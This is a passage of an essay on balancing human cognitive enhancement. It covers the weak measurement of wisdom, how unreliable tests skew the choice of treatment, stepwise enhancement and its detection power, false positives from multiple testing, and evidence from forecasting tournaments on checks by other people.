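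Wisdom is harder still. In 2021 Igor Grossmann and colleagues had people keep a diary of their social experiences for a month. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person came to reason more wisely about such experiences, by the researchers' standards, than those who wrote in the first person. But different measures of wisdom agree so poorly that a team using another measure might not have found the same improvement. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suspects that wisdom is easier to teach than other forms of intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genetics, partly because there is no wisdom test to collect data with.

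Poor tests can unbalance a programme even when its researchers value reasoning and judgement equally. Suppose they have ten treatments to choose from, whose effects on the two capacities are independent and vary equally. They can measure the effects on reasoning with a reliability of 0.9, but those on judgement with only 0.3. The table gives the expected true gain from the treatment they pick, in standard deviations of the treatments' effects.

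| How they choose | Gain in reasoning | Gain in judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reasoning test alone | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |
| By both tests, weighted equally | 1.03 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| By both tests, weighted for the largest total | 1.27 | 0.42 | 1.69 |

The last method produces the largest total improvement, but three-quarters of it is in reasoning, because maximising the total means relying more on the reasoning test, which the researchers can trust. To get a more balanced improvement, they would need to accept a smaller total gain or develop a better test of judgement. A company that sold its treatment as a way to raise IQ would have little reason to do either.

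### Ways to keep enhancement in balance

One cautious approach is to raise an ability slightly, watch people for years and only then go further. No trial has tested this with cognitive enhancement. Many of the compulsions caused by Parkinson's drugs took years to appear, which is a good reason to watch for a long time. But with genetic methods, reaching the gain of seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes for in steps of half a standard deviation would take 14 generations, or 280 years with 20 years of observation after each step.

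Small steps also make harm harder to detect. If each step lowered self-control by 0.05 standard deviations, comparing 1,000 people who had taken a step with 1,000 who were one step behind would give only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the loss. After 14 steps, the total loss would be 0.7 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore keep comparing enhanced people with unenhanced people, as well as with those one step behind.

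Raising dependent capacities together avoids some of the delay. This worked when breeders selected cows for both milk and fertility, and when developers rewarded AI models for both right answers and admissions of ignorance. In people, a similar trial could combine a stimulant with calibration training, for example, and compare the combination with each alone. None of the trials described here did this. The available methods are also too weak to match a gain in reasoning of seven standard deviations. Playing a game for an hour reduced confirmation bias by about 0.6 standard deviations when measured two months later, and practising self-control may improve it by 0.2.

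Testing a wide range of abilities would make researchers less likely to miss a loss, but it also produces false alarms. If a harmless treatment goes through 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. A sensible compromise is for researchers to name the most worrying losses in advance and repeat the study if they find an unexpected one.

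Researchers have done some direct testing of adjusting the dose to a person's starting level. In 2025 a team that included Cohen Kadosh reported that brain stimulation improved sustained attention more when an algorithm chose the current for each person, and that people who started with poor attention benefited most. The experiment did not measure judgement. For patience, the evidence is indirect. Virginia Tech's *Addicts who live in the moment may benefit most* (2014) describes a reanalysis of five studies with 222 people addicted to stimulants, heroin or tobacco. The least patient became much more patient during treatment, while the most patient hardly changed. Regression to the mean could produce that pattern. But the least patient also reduced their drug use the most, which regression to the mean is less likely to explain because drug use is a separate measure.

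The best evidence is for checks by other people. In the forecasting tournament, where lower scores are better, joining a team improved untrained people's scores from 0.40 to 0.33, a larger improvement than training produced. People were randomly assigned, so the teams probably caused the improvement. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2 per cent of forecasters together in teams of 12. These teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.32 for ordinary untrained teams, though their members were already exceptional forecasters.

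The tournament did not test whether ordinary people can correct someone far more able. Members of a team could follow one another's arguments and look up the same news, which might not be possible with an enhanced colleague. Some checks don't require equal ability, though. The relatives of a Parkinson's patient can notice missing money without knowing anything about dopamine, and anyone who can see what happened can check a forecaster's record.
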